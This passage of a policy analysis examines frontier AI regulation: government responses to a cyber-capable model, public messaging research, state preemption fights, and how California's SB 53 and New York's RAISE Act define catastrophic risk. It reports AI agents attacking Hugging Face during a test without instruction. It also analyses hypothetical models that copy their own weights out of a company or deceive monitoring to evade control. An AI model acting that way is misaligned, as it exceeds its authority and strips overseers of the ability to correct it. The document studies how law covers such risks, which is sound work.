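Officials responded by both restricting and acquiring the technology, often in the same month. A government that sees a tool as a weapon wants to have it and to decide who else does, so it is hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to keep an advantage. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it hoped to see Fable return once the weakness was fixed. This sounds like ordinary safety regulation, but the order divided users by nationality, which has little to do with whether the safeguards worked.

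The administration was less firm about rules for developers. Politico had reported in May that the White House was drafting an order that would require companies to submit their most advanced models for federal review. But the order Trump signed provides for voluntary testing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

### Allies and rivals

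European politicians reacted less to Anthropic's warning than to the American shutdown. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. Both wanted more national AI capacity, and a dispute over hacking was reason enough for them, without any appeal to AGI.

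In August, officials in Beijing saw systems like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. In his September article, Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not claim that anyone had used either against China. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. Chen's alarm fits that argument because it rested only on the models' abilities.

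Chinese security firms and state universities are building AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). This trade-site report is weak evidence that Mythos started the work. Martin mentions leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries, so the ambition probably did not come from Anthropic.

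China has also considered restrictions. A social-media account that often signals official thinking proposed tiers of access to future models based on their power and risk. The day after Chen's article, the Cyberspace Administration of China published nonbinding guidance that names loss of control as a core risk. Warnings about Mythos were probably not the only cause of these steps, since OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July.

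### How much the warning added

Some of this would have happened even if Anthropic had said nothing. According to one official, every American intelligence agency already used Anthropic's models. DARPA had run a competition for AI that finds software flaws, so the Pentagon already understood why that ability mattered. Intelligence services also issue such warnings themselves. In June the Five Eyes, an alliance of American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warned that frontier AI could reshape cyber operations within months.

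Governments learned from Anthropic's announcement which model to ask for, and the refusal to release it probably raised its perceived value, much as Thatcher's ban did for *Spycatcher*. An advocate who repeats in a parliamentary hearing that AI can hack networks reveals much less, because the intelligence services have already heard it. The claim that warnings about concrete harms are discreet fails for cyberattacks mainly because the developers and testers who measure the danger have to publish something about it, and governments read what they publish.

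OpenAI has since published a similar signal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber ability, one step above High on its own scale. Critical is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards when testing finds it. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced requests. Anyone who wants safeguards should welcome this, but foreign intelligence services can also use the label to identify which model is worth stealing.

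Governments still learn something narrower from a cyber warning than they might from the AGI-stakes case. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) object to the notion of AGI as a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence gives its owner a decisive advantage. They fear that a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project could spark a militarised race with China. A spy agency that wants Mythos wants a better tool for work it already does, and it can get one by asking for access, without trying to overpower every rival at once. But hacking ability comes inside general-purpose models. Once Washington decided that hacking made Mythos a security matter, it claimed a say over every later model of that strength, whatever else the model could do.

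### The four harms compared

An advocate would ideally pick a harm that directs regulators to frontier models without giving governments a reason to want those models for themselves. Fraud and child safety give governments no such reason, but laws on them need not touch the largest developers. Cyberattacks direct regulators to frontier models but also give governments a reason to want those models. The British results show a gap between the newest models and those released a few months earlier, although Anthropic executives expect comparable tools to be widely available within 6 to 24 months, according to LiFO. Biological uplift comes closest to meeting both conditions, which may be one reason advocates rely on it so heavily, but researchers dispute how large the uplift is.

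| Harm | Strategic value revealed | Who learns it | Tie to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: the same ability serves espionage, sabotage and defence | Intelligence services, militaries and rival governments | Close for now, and weaker as the ability spreads to cheaper models |
| Biological weapons | Low for states that can run their own programmes, higher for groups without expertise | Mainly terrorist groups and individuals | Close, because the concern is expert-level help, though attackers still need materials |
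| Fraud | Very low, apart from the use of cloned voices in political disinformation | Mainly criminals, and propaganda services that already know the technique | Weak: cheap tools are enough |
| Harm to children | Almost none | Offenders, but no government seeking power | Weak: ordinary image generators and "nudify" apps are enough |

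## Which harms win support, and does that support reach frontier AI rules?

Biological uplift may be the best harm for directing regulators to frontier models, but when researchers compare messages, threats to jobs and to children move the public more. Laws addressing either threat need not cover frontier developers, so public support for the harm-based case may never become support for frontier rules.

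### Which messages move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, including human extinction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average. This forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate many of them highly.

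Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and all three got similar scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the abstract, they came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

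The study comes from advocates at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State who want the public to press for AI rules, and it tests a strategy they also recommend. It measures each message's strength relative to the others, so a message could come last and still persuade many people, and nobody in the study had to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, which is few enough for one to shift the average. A message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality pulled down the mental health average. Without it, respondents chose that theme's messages as best about as often as worst. Different wording might have helped existential risk too.

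The results only partly fit the harm-based case. Jobs, the strongest theme, is not among the four harms that advocates of that case usually name, and the researchers tested no messages on fraud or cyberattacks. In their focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Children's safety is probably more useful to a campaigner, since people in both parties care about it and already expect the law to protect children.

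People who ignore messages about extinction may still worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they have this worry. Similar shares worried about AI's effect on jobs (57%) and relationships (60%) in Seismic's own survey of five countries in June 2025, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI's low salience is therefore a larger obstacle than a lack of concern, and advocates can try to address this by linking AI to an issue people already rank highly.

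### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Even a weak message could do damage if it distracted people from harms they care about more. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated what AI might do.

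The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group in the third experiment, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

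Trippenbach and colleagues measured what would prompt people to act, while Hoes and Gilardi measured whether one worry displaces another. Their findings are compatible, because talk of extinction may recruit few people without harming a campaign about deepfakes. Advocates probably don't need to leave out AGI to protect public concern about present harms, at least judging by the effect of reading some headlines once. The experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do.

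These results also do not show whether extinction talk draws money and officials' attention away from present harms, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. They therefore do not answer AlgorithmWatch's objection, which applies mainly to budgets.

### The 99–1 vote

Support for child safety has helped protect state AI laws at least once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took up the idea in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*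 describes opposition from parents whose children had died.

Cruz then tried to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected partly because the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety. StateScoop reported that they were close to a five-year version that would exempt some laws, including those that protect children online. Blackburn dropped the deal on the evening of 30 June. She said the provision could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" (Tech Policy Press, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said the compromise did nothing to protect children or consumers (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike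 AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025).

The margin overstates how strongly senators felt, because by then Cruz himself was urging them to remove the provision. Child safety was one of several motives. Governors were defending their states' power to make law, and Blackburn also wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians and other artists. Still, the compromise's main concession to her side was an exemption for laws protecting children, which she judged too weak.

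The vote left states free to regulate frontier developers, and California enacted SB 53 that September, but frontier safety benefited by luck. Blackburn said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework, neither of which is about testing frontier models. If Cruz had offered her an exemption she trusted, she might have accepted a deal that froze every state law on catastrophic risk.

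### Two plans in one Utah bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, tried to join the two causes. His HB 286, which Utah legislators considered in early 2026, covered developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fell on those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They would have had to publish a public safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

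A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to what it called "an unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports these events and takes the letter's wording from The Next Web.

The committee vote is some evidence that a frontier bill can pass easily in a conservative state when it also protects children, although committees often approve bills that later fail. The White House opposed the bill despite its child protections and, as quoted, didn't distinguish between the two plans when it called the whole bill unfixable. If the administration had wanted only to stop state rules on catastrophic risk, it could have asked Utah to drop the public safety plan and keep the child protection plan,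 which might also have divided the bill's supporters.

Fiefia's bill does not seem to have hurt him with voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. But he had also written a popular-sounding law that lets people move their data between social media services, so we can't tell from the result how much voters cared about frontier models.

### What the federal drafts would spare

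Preemption proposals in Congress treat the two causes differently. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but leave alone state laws on how people use or deploy the models. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards that replaced them.

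The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the same two representatives, is more explicit. According to Broadband Breakfast, one section would bar states from imposing duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A savings clause would leave state rules that protect minors untouched. If the act became law and Utah passed HB 286, the state could probably keep the child protection plan but not the public safety plan.

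In return, the bill would give advocates of frontier rules federal requirements for audits and incident reports. How good that trade looks depends on whether one expects Congress to write strong rules and update them, or to pass one law and then neglect it while AI improves. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the more pessimistic view of the June draft, saying it would turn today's minimum standards into a federal ceiling that states could not exceed.

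The alternative is floor preemption, in which the federal law overrides only weaker state laws and states may go further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act along these lines and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research behind more capable successors with little human involvement. If Congress passed it, the savings clause for minors would matter much less, because stricter state rules of either kind would survive.

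### How a coalition comes apart

An opponent can split a coalition built on several harms by satisfying only some of its members. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 35 mainly want to protect children, 20 mainly want rules for frontier developers, and 45 are close to the industry and want neither. A bill that does both passes with 55 votes. But the 45 can offer the 35 a law that protects children and also bars states from regulating frontier models, which would pass with 80 votes. The 20 would then lose both the bill and the chance to try again in the states.

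The advocates who worry most about AGI are the most likely to be left out. Parents have a vivid grievance and many allies, so they are worth placating. Frontier safety has fewer voters behind it, and advocates' silence about AGI makes it even easier to overlook. Trippenbach and colleagues warn of a version of this danger in their own strategy, in which a campaign on present harms could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. These would calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity.

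Bundling also brings votes that frontier advocates could not have won alone. In the example, 20 members with no partners would have lost anyway. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped state frontier laws along with other state AI laws, and it failed because governors, parents, unions and musicians opposed it for their own reasons. A coalition that might later split is usually better than none, except when the deal that splits it takes away powers states already have, as preemption does.

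Coalition partners can also refuse deals that would divide them. Blackburn turned down an exemption for children's laws, but she did so because she thought it inadequate, and a stronger savings clause might satisfy her. Frontier safety groups have defended their partners' causes. The June draft offered much of what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wanted for his own cause, and he praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He still opposed its preemption of state laws, partly because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

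A bill's drafting affects how easily opponents can split it. HB 286 had separate plans for public safety and for children, so Congress could preserve one and override the other without rewriting either. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend measures that serve both causes, such as testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protections. A state law that required one audit of a model for every serious harm, including harm to children, would be harder to divide. Even then, a company could argue in court that the savings clause covered only the part of the audit dealing with minors.

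### What voters said in November 2026

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the figure as 56%. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% called the issue crucial and 33% called it a major factor, but they say the question was only about data centres.

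That difference matters because someone can oppose a data centre without having any view about the models inside it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found the same pattern, with AI data centres a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers, reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres. In August, the same researchers had asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their own communities. Of the 65% who were opposed, more cited environmental damage (28%) than the effect on their quality of life (15%), a general distrust of AI and its makers (13%) or higher utility bills (10%).

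In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called it a crucial factor in their vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). About nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. When voters had to name one top issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

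Six months earlier, only 1% of likely voters in contested congressional districts had said AI should be Congress's top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026). That figure can't be compared with the quarter of voters who called AI crucial in the AP's November poll, because Navigator let people choose only one issue, while AP respondents could call many issues crucial. AI's salience probably rose over the year, since more and more Republicans, including Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, changed their positions on data centres as opposition grew.

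None of this supports the harm-based case as its advocates usually make it, because these polls do not show voters choosing candidates over bioweapons, cyberattacks, fraud or chatbots that harm children. Voters' AI worries were mostly about electricity, water, noise and, as Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* notes, jobs. This fits the message test, in which jobs did best. Opposition to data centres also shows that a concrete harm can put direct pressure on frontier developers, who need the centres to train their models. But a town that refuses a data centre cannot stop the developer from building it elsewhere, and learns nothing about how the developer tests its models.

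Some winners had made the case based on AGI's stakes. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, proposed banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, campaigned mainly against a local data centre but also called for a pause in AI development. It is unclear which of the two his voters wanted, but his win shows that a candidate can call for a pause and still be elected.

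Cyberattacks may lead to frontier rules even with less support from voters. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity because AI agents have recently broken into companies' systems. Cantwell has proposed that developers promptly report serious incidents, including dangerous cyber abilities, loss of control over autonomous agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. A legislator concerned about hacking can evidently come to address loss of control too. But concrete harm isn't the whole explanation, because the July attack on Hugging Face was also a warning about control. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test of their hacking skills, without anyone having told them to.

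## How do California and New York define a catastrophe in law?

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is roughly the risk that a frontier model will contribute, in one of a few listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Most of the duties in both laws depend on this definition, so the laws give developers little reason to assess or report dangers outside it.

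Neither act mentions AGI or superintelligence in its operative text. Their definition of a catastrophe covers weapons and hacking, but it also covers a model that evades human control, which is central to the AGI-stakes case.

### California's definition, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The AGORA database reproduces the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

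The definition first requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, but the act defines neither word. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could have anticipated it, and material if it is serious enough to affect a decision. The act sets no minimum probability, so a developer and the state's attorney general could agree that a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and still disagree about whether the risk is material. A company that has publicly warned of a danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

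The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company, so the other three words also cover unreleased models, including those the developer uses internally (known as internal deployment).

These activities must "materially contribute" to the harm. The act sets no minimum share, so a company whose model helped a terrorist release a pathogen may have contributed materially, even though the terrorist is more to blame.

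The harm must also include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count.

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", which the act does not define. In that incident, the model must have done at least one of the things the act lists.

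On the weapons route, the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a person can do everything else.

On the crime route, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes theft by false pretence, which covers some fraud. The model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which excludes many attacks. A hacker who has a model write malicious code and then directs the break-in himself is supervising it. The 2025 intrusion in which an attacker automated 80–90% of the effort would meet this condition only if the remaining human involvement was not meaningful.

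The control route involves a model evading the control of its developer or user. This is broader than the usual sense of loss of control, because the act doesn't require that people be unable to stop or correct the model afterwards.

Legislators knew they were adding loss of control to the act, whose findings name it alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Before a hearing in September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described AGI to Assembly members in their analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), including the idea that it could build its own successor. This is some evidence that legislators will write loss of control into a law when somebody explains it to them, which counts against leaving the subject out.

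### Does every route need a casualty or damage figure?

Under California's law, weapons assistance, autonomous crime and evasion of control count as catastrophic risks only if they could contribute to the specified level of casualties or damage. Some summaries present them as separate triggers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists them and the casualty and damage figures as alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, a model that ignored its user's instructions for a minute or stole ten dollars would pose a catastrophic risk.

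A risk qualifies under the statute only if it meets a casualty or damage threshold and also arises through one of the listed routes. The deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", a phrase that introduces the list of routes. Committee staff read it the same way, writing that the harm "must arise from a single incident" in which the model takes a listed route.

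The reporting rules support this reading. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and they must separately report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If evading control were catastrophic in itself, the first duty would already cover such injuries, and legislators would have had little need for the second.

However, the figures apply to potential harm, so a model that has hurt nobody can still pose a catastrophic risk if there is a foreseeable and material chance that it will cause harm on that scale in one of the ways the law lists.

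### What the definition leaves out

The definition excludes risk from information that a model provides if people can already find it in a substantially similar form elsewhere, which makes it a rough legal version of uplift. The other source can't be a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so a company cannot excuse its chatbot by pointing to a rival's. Committee staff explained that a search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one.

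The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the National Security Agency lawfully used a frontier model to attack a foreign network, the damage would not count, however large. The definition therefore leaves out much of what interested the federal government in Mythos.

The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

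### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, was broader. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, used the term "hazardous capability", meaning a model's capacity to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. A later version, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), used "critical harm" instead. This term covered mass casualties, without specifying a number, and damage of at least $500 million. The definition listed ways such harm could be caused, ending with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity.

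SB 1047 would also have imposed stronger duties, requiring developers to hire independent auditors, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

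The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold for a catastrophe at harm to more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and treated helping with a cyberattack as a dangerous capability. The committee wrote in its July analysis that this would capture "only the most dire situations".

By September, Wiener had narrowed the bill further to answer its opponents. The amendments removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and help with cyberattacks from the definition. Crimes now counted only if the model acted with no meaningful human involvement, where the draft had allowed a limited amount. The amendments also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to update who the law covers.

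The casualty threshold fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. This widened the definition, but only by adding disasters with 51 to 100 victims that also meet every other condition. The narrower routes probably removed more disasters than the lower threshold added, because people direct most cyberattacks.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE as first passed (2025) | SB 53 draft (July 2025) | SB 53 as signed, RAISE as amended |
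|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must it be one incident? | No | No | No: a scheme or course of conduct also counts | Yes |
| Helping a person carry out a cyberattack | Counts if the instructions are precise and the target is critical infrastructure | Counts only if the model acts without meaningful human intervention | Counts | Does not count |
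| Evading control | Not a separate route | Not a separate route | A listed route | A listed route |
| Other harms of similar severity | Count | Do not count | Do not count | Do not count |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### How New York came to use the same words

SB 1047 also inspired New York's bill, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version legislators first passed, defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Any crime that requires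 intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, which covers many more crimes than California's list.

This version gave developers a defence that California's lacks. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. California's test, that the developer "materially contribute" to the harm, is easier to meet.

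The first version also banned developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training, development and evaluation, so the ban could have applied before any public release.

New York's amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has a definition of catastrophic risk that matches California's clause for clause, including the exclusions. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the original bill unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, agreed to replace most of the text with California's wording (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 (AGORA, *New York A6453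 (RAISE Act)*, 2025), and the amendments became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York expanded its definition of a catastrophe to include harm from models that evade control, and it lowered the casualty threshold. It also dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models. California's legislators had already dropped theirs after the veto of SB 1047, so New York's ban was the last rule in either state that would have used the definition of a catastrophe to prohibit anything.

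### What developers must do

The duties apply to frontier developers, which are those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Some apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state. These are:

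- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets, which determine how it works), or their alteration or removal, if this leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

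One injured person can be enough for the first and third of these, and the last requires no injury, so developers may have to report events far smaller than a catastrophe. The deadline for reporting is 15 days from discovery in California, and in New York it is 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. In both states, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

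A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, and how it handles internal deployment, including the possibility that a model gets around oversight. It must include summaries of its risk assessments in the public report on each model. It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

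Neither state forbids developers from releasing a model they believe poses a catastrophic risk. A developer must disclose a summary of its assessment and comply with its own framework, so if it has promised to withhold such a model, releasing the model breaks the law. But it may rewrite the promise before the release, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under these provisions. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model,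 and 30% for repeat offences. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, the same maximums as in the first version of RAISE.

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and to pay for the new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the act. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. From 2028 the department will publish an annual report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

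California bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. The definition that applies to these employees covers any foundation model a frontier developer makes, so they can report dangers from models too small for the law's other duties. New York's final act omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

### An engineered outbreak that kills 60

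Five hypothetical cases show how the definition works. In the first, an amateur uses a frontier model to create a pathogen and releases it in a train station, killing 60 people.

This case fits the definition best. The model helps make a biological weapon, more than 50 people die, and a single release would probably count as a single incident even if the deaths occurred over several weeks. The company could still argue that the model's help fell short of "expert-level assistance" or that the same information was publicly available. A court might have to compare the attacker's conversations with the published literature.

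The July draft of SB 53 and the first version of RAISE would not have covered an event that killed 60 people unless it also seriously injured about 40 others. An outbreak that kills 60 people would probably cause at least that many serious illnesses, though.

### A $1 billion fraud wave

Suppose criminals use voice cloning to cheat 50,000 people out of $20,000 each, $1 billion in total. The crime route includes theft by false pretence, but the damage must come from a "single incident". Each victim suffered a separate theft, so the losses can't be added together. The damage must also be "more than" $1 billion, so exactly that amount would not qualify. If people chose the victims and ran the calls, the theft would also fail the test of "no meaningful human oversight".

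A prosecutor might argue that a whole fraud campaign was one incident, but that is hard to maintain because legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft. The definition would cover a model that, on its own initiative, drained $1.1 billion from a payment system in one operation. It misses most fraud, which usually consists of many small thefts.

### Sixty suicides linked to one chatbot

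If sixty people killed themselves over two years after long conversations with the same chatbot, the deaths would exceed 50, but they would be separate incidents, and none of the routes would fit well. California's list of crimes includes murder and assault but not encouraging suicide, which is a separate offence in the state. The chatbot would not have helped anyone make a weapon, and because it was answering its users, it would not obviously have evaded anyone's control.

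The act's reporting rule might cover a suicide that a chatbot encouraged. Developers must report a loss of control that causes even one death, and the act does not define loss of control. If the company had trained the chatbot to direct suicidal users to a helpline and it encouraged them to kill themselves instead, a lawyer could argue that the company had lost control of it. This is probably a stretch, because ordinary malfunctions would then count as loss of control whenever they hurt someone.

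Legislators can address these suicides through other laws, as New York has with its chatbot rules, and SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. But a campaigner who used the suicides to win support for a frontier AI law like SB 53 would get a law that does not clearly cover such deaths.

### A model that copies itself out of the company

If a model copies its own weights to an outside server but causes no deaths or damage, no catastrophe has happened, even though evading the developer's control is a listed route to one. The escape might still pose a catastrophic risk if there is a foreseeable and material chance that the copy will cause harm on the required scale.

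Whether the developer must report the escape depends on how it happened. The duties to report stolen or copied weights and loss of control apply only if someone dies or is injured. If nobody is hurt, the developer must report the escape only if the model tricked the company's monitoring system in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model used a server permission that an engineer had left open, it deceived nobody, so the developer apparently need not report it as an incident. The state might learn of it months later from a confidential summary of risks from internal use.

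California's July draft would have required a report of any unauthorised removal of weights, even if no one was injured. The first version of New York's RAISE Act counted the "escape" of weights as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The signed laws are therefore weaker than their drafts on escapes that injure no one, the case that matters most to people worried about loss of control. Regulators would also most want to be warned of these escapes, because they could still act before anyone was hurt.

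### AI that automates its developer's research

Finally, a developer might hand most of its research to its own models and move towards recursive self-improvement. The definition would not cover this, because the models would be doing work their developer assigned, not helping to make weapons, committing crimes or evading control. Nobody would be hurt, and there would be no incident to report.

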